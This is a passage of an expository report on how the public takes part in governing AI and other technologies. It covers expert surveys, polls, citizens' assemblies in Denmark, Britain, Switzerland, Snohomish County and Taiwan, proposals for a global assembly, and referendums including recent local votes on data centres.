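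Specialists also have opinions about how much say the public should get. In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that aims to bring out disagreements about policy (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They invited 203 people who worked on AI policy in Europe, and 29 took part, mostly academics, officials and think-tank staff.

In the first round, participants rated the prospect of the European Union setting up new ways for citizens to take part in governing AI, such as citizen panels. On scales from 1 to 5, it averaged 4.14 for desirability but 2.82 for probability. They ranked citizen participation last among five priorities for governing AI.

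Participation's last place means less than it seems to, because its average rank was 3.14 and the top priority's was 2.81, a tiny difference among 22 people. Some of them also complained that the ranking questions were hard to answer. When another question asked them to choose the three most important gaps in the EU's approach, 45 per cent chose the lack of ways for citizens to take part. That tied for second place, behind the power of large American companies.

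Participants' comments suggest why the probability was low. Several worried about token exercises, and one thought it more important to first create the decision-making bodies that would receive citizens' views. Ojanen and colleagues also mention an earlier Delphi study in which citizens' juries were among the least popular ways of dealing with AI's ethical problems, so not all European specialists share this panel's enthusiasm.

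### Estimating what an informed public would want

Since experts differ from the public in sex, employer and much else, their opinions are a poor guide to what the public would think if it knew more. Political scientists have tried to estimate this directly from surveys. An informed-preference estimate takes three steps:

1. Measure how much each person knows, for example with a quiz, on a scale K from 0 to 1.
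2. Fit a model that predicts each person's opinion from K and from demographic traits D, such as education, age and income. The model lets knowledge have a different effect in different groups.
3. Set K to 1 for everyone, leave D as it is, and average the predicted opinions.

With a single trait, the model might be

Pr(support) = F(α + βK + γD + δKD),

where F turns the sum into a probability and δ captures the difference in knowledge's effect between groups. In the third step, each person's probability becomes F(α + β + γD + δD).

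Suppose a survey asks about a law to license AI systems and groups people by whether they have a degree and whether they scored high or low on a quiz (the figures are invented).

| Group | Share of population | Share scoring high | Support among low scorers | Support among high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 60% | 30% | 65% | 50% |
| Degree | 40% | 60% | 50% | 30% |

Support is 60.5 per cent among people without a degree and 38 per cent among graduates, or 51.5 per cent overall, a narrow majority. Among high scorers, support is 50 per cent for people without a degree and 30 per cent for graduates. If everyone held the opinion of the high scorers in their own group, overall support would be 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42 per cent. Counting only the high scorers' answers would give 39 per cent, which is too low because graduates are over-represented among them.

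Larry Bartels applied this method to six American presidential elections in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), using interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person was. On average, a person's probability of voting for a given candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from the estimate for a fully informed voter with the same traits. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, as the miracle of aggregation predicts, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better.

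Scott Althaus extended the method to policy questions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). His simulated informed public was more liberal than the real one on social questions such as abortion but less keen on a larger federal government, so more knowledge did not consistently move opinion towards one party.

The main objection is that the difference in support may come from traits that are associated with knowledge but that the survey did not measure. In the example, suppose half of the high-scoring graduates work for technology companies, and only 10 per cent of those workers support the licensing law. Among the other half, 50 per cent support it, the same share as among low-scoring graduates. Average support among high scorers is still 30 per cent, but the whole difference comes from where people work, and teaching the low-scoring graduates would not change their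 support. The civics trial by Green and colleagues provides a real example, in which knowledge was associated with support for civil liberties but teaching did not raise that support.

Martin Gilens avoided this problem in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001) by telling randomly chosen survey respondents a specific fact. People who learned that foreign aid was a very small share of the federal budget were less likely to want it cut, and people who learned that crime had been falling were less likely to want more spending on prisons. The effect was greatest among people who knew a lot about politics. They would have scored as informed on a general quiz, although they lacked the relevant fact.

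For AI, it isn't obvious which facts to provide. People may want stricter rules after learning how often a chatbot makes mistakes, or looser ones after learning how many diseases AI might help to cure. Gilens's method can estimate the effect of either fact, but a researcher still has to decide which facts an informed citizen needs.

### What a poll on AI regulation measures

People answering a question about AI may be picturing different technologies. When Gottfried and colleagues asked which technology first came to mind, about three in ten Americans mentioned chatbots and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. The same licensing rule may seem excessive to someone picturing a chatbot and far too weak to someone picturing a killer robot from science fiction.

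In its best-known question on AI, Pew asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) varies the order of the first two answers so that neither always benefits from coming first. But the question doesn't measure how strongly people feel either emotion. Someone who is slightly concerned and not at all excited gives the same answer as someone who is extremely concerned but also fairly excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026. Over the same period, the share who were more excited halved from 18 to 9 per cent, so part of the change may be disappointment.

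The question about too little or too much regulation is similarly broad, because it doesn't specify a rule or its downsides. Someone who wants labels on AI-generated pictures and someone who wants to ban the largest models can both worry that the government won't go far enough. A legislator would learn from their answers that both are dissatisfied, but not which rules they want.

Confidence in regulation also depends on who is in power. In August 2024, under a Democratic president, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under a Republican president, the share had fallen to 61 per cent among Republicans and risen to 74 per cent among Democrats. The national total rose only from 62 to 67 per cent because these shifts partly offset each other. The answers probably largely reflect trust in the president's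 party.

Many people don't have a settled answer. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, 43 per cent of the public expected AI to harm them personally and 24 per cent expected it to benefit them, but a third were unsure. If all of the unsure decided that AI would benefit them, the optimists would be a majority. Surveys without a "not sure" option hide this uncertainty, because people tend to answer anyway. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing a fictitious law, the 1975 Public Affairs Act, and about a third gave an opinion.

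A poll can also show that people want something without showing how much they want it. At the end of 2025, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, yet fewer than one in a hundred named technology as the country's most important problem. The latter question counts only first choices, so an issue that everyone ranked second would score zero. A worker who fears that AI will take her job may also answer "the economy" or "unemployment", so some concern about AI may be counted under those answers.

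There is little sign so far that concern about AI has changed how Americans rank issues. Most of the rise in concern happened between 2022 and 2023, and the national figure has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. AI could still become more important to voters if people who were already concerned came to feel more strongly, but Pew's question doesn't measure that. Researchers could test this better by asking people to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates whose positions on AI, taxes and health care vary at random. If people picked a candidate with a worse health policy to get stricter rules on AI, researchers could estimate how much they would give up on health care for those rules, and repeat the test each year to see whether the trade-off had changed.

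## Citizens' assemblies on technology and what governments did with them

Unlike most polls, citizens' assemblies and similar panels produce specific recommendations. We can therefore see what citizens propose after studying a technology, and check whether anyone in government acts on their recommendations.

### Denmark's consensus conferences

In the mid-1980s the Danish parliament set up a Board of Technology to assess new technologies and promote public debate about them. The Board held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and farming. A typical panel had about 14 lay members, who spent two weekends learning the basics and choosing their questions. They then questioned experts in public, withdrew to write a joint report, and presented it to the experts, the press and politicians. The experts could correct factual errors but not change the panel's conclusions.

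The Danish parliament sometimes did what the panels wanted. After the 1987 conference it left genetically modified animals out of its first biotechnology research programme, and after a 1989 conference on food irradiation it allowed the treatment only for dried spices. But politicians may not have needed much persuading, since they had passed a strict law on gene technology in 1986, before any panel met. Richard Sclove, who criticised the American Office of Technology Assessment for leaving out laypeople, promoted the conferences as a model for the United States.

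Parliament funded the Board that ran the panels, and the Board chose subjects that politicians were likely to debate soon. Few later assemblies have had this advantage. But the Board depended on public money, and it became a private foundation in 2012 after the government withdrew its funding.

### Britain's GM Nation?

In 2003 the British government paid for a national debate, called *GM Nation?*, before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. Malcolm Grant, who chaired the debate's steering board, explains in the Open University's *GM* that the board wanted the government to commit to listening, unlike in a conventional consultation.

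Anyone could take part. The Open University describes six regional events, between 400 and 700 further meetings around the country, and about 37,000 feedback forms. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, reports in *Most Britons oppose GM crops* that people said on 54 per cent of the forms that they never wanted the crops grown in Britain. Only 2 per cent accepted them in any circumstances.

The organisers wondered whether a silent majority thought differently, so they also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. These people met in ten small groups, spent two weeks finding out more, and met again. They began less hostile and less certain than the people at the open meetings. By the end they saw more possible benefits, especially for medicine and poor countries, but they were also more worried about the risks and did not want the government to hurry.

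A separate survey found similarly mixed views. The pollster MORI interviewed 1,363 people that summer for the debate's independent evaluators, who later described the problems of judging such an exercise in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005). The survey found that 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither, according to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*. Ipsos' *GM Food* adds that 85 per cent thought too little was known about its long-term effects on health, while 45 per cent expected it to benefit consumers.

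The open meetings therefore reflected widespread unease but exaggerated how many people firmly opposed the technology. Nick Pidgeon, who led the evaluation, made much the same judgement in FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004), saying that the survey broadly mirrored several of the debate's main conclusions. The 54 and 36 per cent figures come from different questions, so we can't subtract one from the other. Still, the 1,363 interviews were a better guide to the strength of opposition than the 37,000 forms from people who chose to take part.

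In March 2004 the government announced that it saw no scientific case for banning all GM crops. It approved one type of maize in principle, with conditions, and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape because field trials had found that the way farmers grew them harmed wildlife. The company behind the maize withdrew it within weeks, complaining that the conditions made it uneconomic. So British farmers grew no GM crops commercially, as most people at the meetings had wanted, but the field trials and the company's finances explain this better than the debate does. While the debate was still going on, New Statesman (2003) put its cost at £500,000 and called it flawed as a consultation.

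### Forty citizens in French-speaking Switzerland

The most fully documented assembly on AI met in Lausanne in November 2025. The AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss federal university of science and technology, organised it with the University of Geneva. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and received 734 replies to a questionnaire. Of the respondents, 177 were willing to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 of these at random, adjusting the odds so that the group resembled the population in age, sex, education and political leaning.

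The draw corrected some of the bias. People with a degree made up 44 per cent of all who replied, 49 per cent of the volunteers and 37.5 per cent of the final members. But only 2.5 per cent of the people invited were willing to attend, and the final members were unusually regular voters.

The assembly met over two weekends and did not use AI in its work. On the first weekend, Marcel Salathé, a director of the EPFL centre, explained how AI developed, how it works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the Swiss parliament discussed regulation, data security and dependence on foreign technology. The assembly members then sorted their concerns into eight groups of issues and voted on them. On the second weekend they cut the eight groups to five and drafted proposals in small teams for everyone to debate and amend on a large screen.

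The 20 proposals included:

- a new federal office for AI and new technologies
- lasting public funding for AI research
- a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses
- a label for work made by humans, and a right for authors to refuse AI the use of their work
- an independent body to audit whether AI meets ethical standards
- a task force against cybercrime that uses AI.

No government had commissioned the assembly, so none had promised to respond to its proposals. The EPFL report presents the proposals as material for academic and political debate and records no official response. Salathé hopes to repeat the exercise across Switzerland, according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*.

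The members asked for more research money and named EPFL as a possible recipient, after spending four days there with an EPFL professor as their main teacher. They may have held this view before they arrived, since 57 per cent of the people surveyed beforehand trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent who trusted technology companies. The members also rated EPFL highly for neutrality, but a host with nothing to gain would have left less doubt about its influence. At the end, the members reported a more favourable view of AI, much as people did after Meta's forums, but this assembly had no control group.

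### Snohomish County, Washington

The assembly in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, had a narrower question and a much closer link to government. The county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use a civic assembly, the local name for a citizens' assembly, to help it write rules for its own use of AI. HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) reports that the council was expected to say which proposals it would and would not carry out, and why.

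Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, sent 15,000 letters to random addresses. Its staff also delivered about 250 by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that 40 residents began work in early May 2026. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* says that 40 finished, while KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by a reporter who attended, says 29. If 40 started and 29 finished, more than a quarter dropped out. The members worked for about 40 hours over three weekends and were paid $500 each, or $12.50 an hour, below the state's minimum wage.

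The members heard from university specialists in technology and law, company leaders and Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway. They also studied a list of AI tools the county already used, including cameras that read licence plates and a system that suggests questions to emergency call handlers. On the second weekend they acted out possible situations, such as a caller reporting a heart attack to an automated operator that does not treat the call as urgent. These role-plays were closer to foresight training than anything in the Swiss programme, although nobody tested whether they changed what the members proposed.

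No county employees spoke. The county executive's office said it kept them away to protect the assembly's independence, but several members wanted to question the people whose work they were regulating. Their absence probably made some of the proposals worse. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15 per cent, and others preferred 5 per cent. The right limit depends on how serious a mistake would be and how often staff make the same mistake without AI, and county staff were the most likely to know both.

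Each recommendation needed 80 per cent support in an anonymous vote, and 35 of more than 50 passed. Members wanted people to make all final decisions. They also asked the county to disclose when staff use AI to answer emails, tell residents when they are talking to a machine, and give them legal recourse if their data leaks. Their most ambitious proposal was a permanent oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees.

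The high threshold makes the result more informative than most votes by a small group. If informed residents were evenly split on a proposal, and the 29 members were a random sample voting independently, at least 24 would support it only about one time in 3,700. The actual members volunteered and had influenced each other for weeks, so the true probability is higher, but a proposal that passed was still unlikely to be one that half the county would reject after similar study. The threshold also lets six members block any proposal. A recommendation that AI should help employees and not replace whole departments failed with 79 per cent support, which corresponds to 23 of 29 votes, one short of passing.

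The members presented their report on 8 July. The council publicly recognised their work, according to the headline of *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026), but that does not mean it adopted their proposals. Jared Mead, a councillor who backed the project, had said in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) that the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it filed the proposals away.

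The council acted sooner on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, although the assembly had barely been allowed to discuss them. Some members wanted to talk about data centres' environmental effects, but facilitators kept steering them back to the official question. The organisers said they needed to concentrate on what the county directly controls. The dissatisfied members wrote their own environmental proposals, which ended up in an appendix. In June, before the assembly delivered its report, the council imposed an emergency halt on data centre development for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). Data centres were clearly within the county's control, and the members could have given the council advice it was about to need.

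Ireland may go further than either. A citizens' jury there has considered AI in health care, and a parliamentary committee has repeatedly called for a national citizens' assembly on AI. Such an assembly could matter more in Ireland than elsewhere, because an earlier one on abortion led to the 2018 referendum. But the committee can only recommend an assembly; parliament has to vote to set one up, and the government normally controls that vote.

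### Present uses and distant dangers

Neither the Swiss nor the American assembly proposed much about catastrophic risk. The question put to the Snohomish assembly excluded it. The Swiss members could choose their own issues. In a survey of the people they were drawn from, 63 per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 40 per cent made preventing this one of their two priorities for Swiss policy. Yet none of the members' proposals dealt with testing the most capable systems, limiting their development or preparing for an emergency. The members came closest in their preamble, where they asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself and warned that it might be developing too fast for politics to keep up.

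*World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that safety would not come up by default in most assemblies. The Swiss case partly bears this out, since members worried about safety but made no proposals on it. Perhaps they doubted that Switzerland could do anything about systems built in California or China. The format may also have discouraged such proposals, because each small group had two days to turn an issue into practical measures, and a label for human-made art is easier to draft than a policy on uncontrollable machines. The talks described in the EPFL report also gave members little information about safety.

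Organisers could put catastrophic risk in the question and invite specialists who disagree about it. That would steer the assembly, but so would leaving the subject out. A fair compromise would be to require the assembly to consider the risk but leave it free to conclude that no action is needed.

Some proposals about present uses might also help with later problems, because citizens can ask for a body to watch for harms they can't predict. The proposed Snohomish oversight board would sort systems by risk and arrange audits, and one member argued for it because new issues would arise after the assembly ended. Canadian assemblies on online speech made similar proposals, including a digital regulator and an ombudsperson, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

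It's less clear whether the citizens told officials much that experts would not have. Human control, disclosure and regular audits already appear in the OECD's principles for AI and the European Union's AI Act. Al Hleileh, who runs a company that works with local governments and spoke to the Snohomish assembly, thought its members asked different questions from those he usually hears. They asked what happens to residents' data when another firm buys the supplier, and whether people would ever find out that an algorithm had influenced a decision about their permit. These are good questions, but Hleileh was a guest of the assembly and may have been inclined to praise it.

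The Swiss members' most unusual idea was to give more money to sports clubs, scouts and theatres so that people would keep meeting in person. A technical committee would probably never think of this as AI policy. The idea fits the division of labour between predicting and valuing, since the members contributed little on how AI will develop but had clear views on what they did not want to lose.

Expert advice can become law more easily. Washington State also had an AI task force of officials, specialists and interest groups. According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, it made eleven recommendations over two years, and legislators introduced bills covering eight of them. The task force was advising the people who could write the law, and they had asked for its reports, though a bill that is introduced may not pass.

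### Who answers an open consultation

Governments more often ask the public to send in comments. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined three such consultations on AI.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | National plan for ethical AI | Responsible AI |
| Time to reply | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 | Two months in 2023 |
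| Comments | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) | Individuals (36%) |

About one in a million Americans replied, and about one in 50,000 Australians. Colombia's ministry classed only one of its 73 respondents as a private individual. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 further parts, which might have discouraged people without a professional interest. None of the three governments advertised widely.

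Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the governments was truly responsive. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed and kept the draft's structure. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments and used relevant ones, but the plan did not show where. Their conclusion is a little harsh on Australia, which also held meetings that drew about 550 people, published a response linking concerns to planned actions, and set up a temporary group of expert advisers.

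The American case shows how hard it is to tell whether public comments influenced a decision. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and the agency's final report advised against restricting them for the time being. The comments may have persuaded the agency, or it may have already held that view. To show whether comments changed its position, a government could publish its provisional view before asking for them, then explain each change.

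Citizens' assemblies have fewer participants than these consultations had comments, but most of those participants would never have replied to an official notice. They also have time to study the subject and must deal with people who disagree with them. An open consultation is a poor way to learn what most people want, but it is better for finding people with rare expertise, such as an engineer who knows that a proposed test won't work.

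### Do governments adopt the recommendations?

The best-known figures on how often authorities follow recommendations come from the OECD's review of deliberative processes. The review covered almost 300 cases but had data on this for only 55. In about three quarters of those 55, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in about one in ten they had carried out none. The 55 probably have a better record than the rest, because an authority that ignored a report has little reason to track what happened to its recommendations.

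Counting also treats all recommendations as equal. Suppose Snohomish County trains its staff and publishes a list of its AI tools but rejects the oversight board. It could claim to have adopted two of the three proposals, even though it might have adopted those two anyway and it rejected the only one that would limit its freedom.

The French climate convention of 2019–20 shows the risk of promising too much. President Macron said he would pass on its proposals "without a filter". The 150 members made 149 proposals, and he immediately rejected three. The government then weakened or dropped many of the others. When the members met again to judge its response, they gave it an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. A smaller promise, such as to give the reasoned replies that the OECD recommends, would be easier to keep and to check.

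Taiwan provides the most hopeful case involving AI. Audrey Tang, whom Frazier (2026) interviewed in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. In March 2024 Tang's ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask about online fraud, including advertisements in which AI-generated celebrities recommended bad investments. About 450 volunteers, chosen to resemble the population, then spent a day discussing the problem in online groups of about ten.

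They proposed that platforms should verify who pays for an advertisement and share liability for victims' losses if they fail to. Tang says more than 85 per cent of participants supported the main measures. Parliament passed a law along these lines in July, and fraudulent advertisements have since fallen steeply, according to Tang.

Four months from discussion to law is remarkably fast, but almost everyone dislikes fraud, the harm was already visible, and the ministry that organised the assembly wanted to act. The account also comes from Tang, whose own ministry ran the project. The case is good evidence that citizens can help design a rule quickly, but weak evidence that they can persuade a reluctant government to restrict a profitable technology because of a danger decades away.

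### Proposals for a global assembly

The main argument for deliberating globally is that the companies building the most powerful AI are in a few countries, but their products affect people everywhere. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for choosing citizens at random. Hélène Landemore defends including everyone on the grounds of cognitive diversity. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) reported that a global assembly was already being set up, although its first subject was climate.

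Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, set out a fuller plan in August 2026. It has three stages:

1. AI companies ask hundreds of millions of their users what AI should do and never do, and AI models combine the answers into a draft within months.
2. People from many countries discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators.
3. Countries hold their own assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A final global assembly, perhaps under the United Nations, approves, changes or replaces the draft.

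If time runs out, the world will at least have the result of an earlier stage. Landemore points to smaller trials, including one in which Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gathered a set of principles from about 1,000 Americans and found that a model trained on those principles was less biased in some respects. The final document would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence over decades although many governments violate it.

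The first stage repeats the main mistake of GM Nation? on a much larger scale, because people who use chatbots and choose to answer are not a representative sample of humanity, however many reply. Landemore accepts that the draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. In many countries, however, that correction took more than a century. She also concedes that AI models compress the variety of human values. Having several models discuss the answers might expose some distortions, though the same few companies would still control the models.

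In September, Landemore and Tang (2026) wrote about the speed of AI development in their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just said that progress at the frontier should be slower, but each company fears that its rivals will not slow down, and the American and Chinese governments have the same fear about each other. Landemore and Tang compare this to a "stag hunt". Hunters who stay together can catch a stag, which feeds everyone well, but if any of them leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and goes after a hare only when he stops trusting the others.

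Suppose, for illustration, that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 4 whatever the rival does, and slowing down while the rival races is worth nothing. A country that believes its rival will slow down with probability *q* can expect 10*q* from slowing down, so it should slow down if *q* is above 40 per cent. If there are four rivals who decide independently, and all of them must slow down, the country needs to be about 80 per cent sure of each, because 0.8⁴ is about 0.41. Small doubts about each rival can therefore keep everyone racing.

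Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. Independent evaluators could check whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace, but companies hire them and set the risk limits they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust the evaluators' findings. Landemore and Tang want a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to serve as a witness that all sides can believe.

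The argument depends on the game being a stag hunt, in which each government prefers a shared slowdown to racing alone. If a government instead values racing alone at 12 and a shared slowdown at 10, then the more certain it is that its rival will slow down, the more it gains by racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and solving it requires penalties as well as trust. Some officials in Washington and Beijing probably see a lead in AI this way. A citizens' assembly might change their minds about what a lead is worth, but it can't inspect a data centre. It would be better suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable, while evaluators measure whether a company has exceeded that level.

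The hardest problem for a global assembly is getting governments to accept its authority. In an assembly of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to world population, about 170 would be Chinese and 40 American. Neither government seems likely to accept the votes of the other 790 on a matter it considers vital to its security. The Chinese members might also be unable to speak freely. An assembly without power could still shape opinion, as Landemore hopes, but that usually takes years.

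Money is a smaller obstacle. The French convention cost more than €5 million for 150 people who shared a language, and a global assembly would also need interpreters and long flights. Even ten times as much would be less than a leading company spends on training a single model. But these companies are the most likely source of money, and they might set questions that suit them, as at Meta's forum on AI agents. Public funding would help only if the funder gave up control of the question. In Snohomish, the organisers did not let members widen the question.

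The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign by about 30 groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published a white paper and recommended ways to include citizens in the next United Nations dialogue on AI. By September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. With a toolkit, local organisers could hold many assemblies cheaply, but they would vary in skill and neutrality, and the United Nations has no obligation to use the results.

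The assembly process may be too slow. Snohomish County took a year from the council's vote to the final report, and it was writing rules only for its own offices. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* treats the delay as partly intentional, since people need time to reach a legitimate decision. That delay is workable when a council is deciding whether to buy software, but not when a company keeps training new models while the assembly meets.

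A better answer is to have assemblies set limits before an emergency, as *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes, so that officials can act quickly within them. The paper also proposes that assemblies review afterwards whether institutions behaved legitimately. An assembly could decide, for example, how strong the evidence of danger must be before a regulator suspends an AI system, and how long the suspension may last without a vote in parliament. The regulator could then act within hours, though parliament would still have to give it the legal power to do so.

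## Votes on technology and the campaigns around them

Officials can ignore an assembly's advice, but they normally have to obey a binding referendum, and every voter can take part in one. However, most voters will spend a few minutes on a question that assembly members study for days. One vote almost never decides the result, so voters have little selfish reason to spend longer.

### Austria's reactor and Switzerland's crops

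Austria had built its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when the government asked citizens whether to switch it on. In 1976 and 1977 the government had organised public debates between experts for and against nuclear power, so voters could at least see that specialists disagreed. The electricity industry and the trade unions wanted the reactor, but the government had still not found a permanent place for its waste. On 5 November 1978, 50.5 per cent of voters said no, a margin of under 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million.

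The vote was probably also about Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he would resign if he lost. This gave opposition supporters a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. The result would have been reversed if one voter in 200 had switched from no to yes, so these votes may have decided it. Lower Austria, where the plant stands, narrowly voted in favour. Vorarlberg, at the other end of the country, voted about 84 per cent against, after a long local campaign against a reactor planned just across the Swiss border.

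Kreisky stayed, and his party won the next election. Within weeks of the referendum, parliament banned nuclear power stations unless a new referendum approved them, and the electricity companies later built a coal-fired station nearby. Germany ran several reactors of the same design for decades without a serious release of radiation, so the Austrians may have given up low-carbon electricity to avoid an accident that would not have happened. But the German reactors' good record can't show whether the risk was acceptable. If each such reactor had a 1 per cent chance of a disaster over its lifetime, there would still be a 96 per cent chance that four of them would all run without one.

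On 27 November 2005, 55.7 per cent of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, with a majority in every canton. The government, most of parliament, the biotechnology industry and many scientists had advised against it, while the farmers' union supported it. Swiss voters receive an official booklet with arguments from both sides, so the majority had access to the government's case.

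In 1998 two thirds of Swiss voters rejected an initiative that would have banned genetically modified animals and any release of modified organisms, after scientists had marched in the streets to defend medical research. The moratorium that voters approved in 2005 was much narrower and did not restrict research. Voters seem to have distinguished between uses of the technology, although opinion may have changed in the seven years between the votes.

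A moratorium can be a good way to handle uncertainty, because it leaves time to gather evidence and is easy to reverse. During Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops, the government funded a 12-million-franc research programme, which concluded in 2012 that the crops posed no special danger to health or the environment but would bring Swiss farmers little profit. Parliament has still extended the moratorium repeatedly, so the evidence made no visible difference to its policy. Extending it would be a failure of foresight if the moratorium was about safety, but a reasonable choice if the Swiss mainly wanted to keep a market for unmodified food.

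### Voting by cue

Voters may not need to understand a measure if they know who supports and opposes it. The political scientist Arthur Lupia tested this in *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994), using five competing car insurance measures on California's November 1988 ballot. The measures were long and technical, and insurers, trial lawyers and consumer groups spent more than $80 million on the campaigns.

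Lupia surveyed 339 people in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. He asked how they had voted, what they knew about the measures' contents, and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each. People who knew little about the contents but knew the industry's position voted much like the best-informed people, while those who knew neither voted differently.

Suppose a voter wants lower premiums and thinks a measure has a 50 per cent chance of delivering them. She believes that insurers oppose 90 per cent of measures that would lower premiums and 30 per cent of those that wouldn't. If a single advertisement tells her that insurers oppose this one, her estimate of the probability that it will lower premiums rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent, without her having read the measure.

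Lupia's survey was small and covered one county. It also compared people who happened to know the industry's position with people who didn't, and the first group may have differed in other ways, such as following politics more closely. The finding is still plausible, because insurers had a clear and well-known interest in the result.

Cues fail in several situations. If insurers opposed 90 per cent of all measures, good or bad, a voter who knew of their opposition would still have only a 50 per cent chance of judging a measure correctly. A company can hide behind a campaign committee with a friendly name. Companies can also take opposite sides because some support a rule that would hurt their rivals more. With a new technology, the industry may not know what a measure would do. Cues also reflect who gains and loses soon, and nobody in the campaign reliably stands to lose from a disaster in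 2070. When a cue is misleading, everyone who follows it makes the same error.

### A page for the voters' pamphlet

Oregon tried to give voters a more trustworthy cue. Starting in 2010, its Citizens' Initiative Review brought together about 20 voters, chosen by lot to resemble the electorate, to study a ballot measure for several days. They questioned both campaigns and independent experts, then wrote a one-page statement of the facts they considered most reliable and the best arguments for and against the measure. The state printed the statement in the pamphlet it sends to every voter.

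In an experiment before the 2010 election, John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues showed some voters, but not others, the review's page on a measure for longer prison sentences. The panel had opposed the measure by 21 votes to 3. About two thirds of those who had not seen the page supported the measure, compared with about 40 per cent of those who had. In later experiments, people who read such pages also answered more factual questions about the measures correctly. Már and Gastil (2020), in *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning*, found that readers learned even when the facts did not suit their party.

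The sentencing measure nevertheless passed with 57 per cent of the vote. Only about four in ten voters had heard of the review by the end of the campaign, and fewer had read the page. The experiments therefore show the page's effect on people who read it, and its effect on a whole election is much smaller. Readers may also copy the panel's conclusion. This is reasonable, since the panel studied the measure and wasn't campaigning for either side, but an error by 20 people can then spread to hundreds of thousands.

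In 2014 a panel reviewed a ballot measure to require labels on genetically modified food and opposed it by 11 votes to 9. The measure lost by 837 votes out of about 1.5 million, after food and seed companies outspent its supporters by roughly two to one. With a margin that small, the panel's review could have changed the outcome, but so could almost any other factor. The review program depended on private donations, which ran short after 2016, so it has not shaped any vote on AI.

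### Forty of forty-one

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres. The side that wanted limits won 40 of these votes, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The same side had won all six votes held earlier in the year.

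The side favoring restrictions won both when it needed a yes vote and when it needed a no vote, so the tendency of unsure voters to vote no to keep things as they are can't explain these results.

Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, used a slightly broader definition and counted 47 measures, 46 of which went the same way. He had built an online tracker for them, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which converted every result to a share for restricting or allowing data centres, whatever the wording. Across about 260,000 votes, 73 per cent were for restriction. The averages varied with what voters were asked:

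| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding question on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
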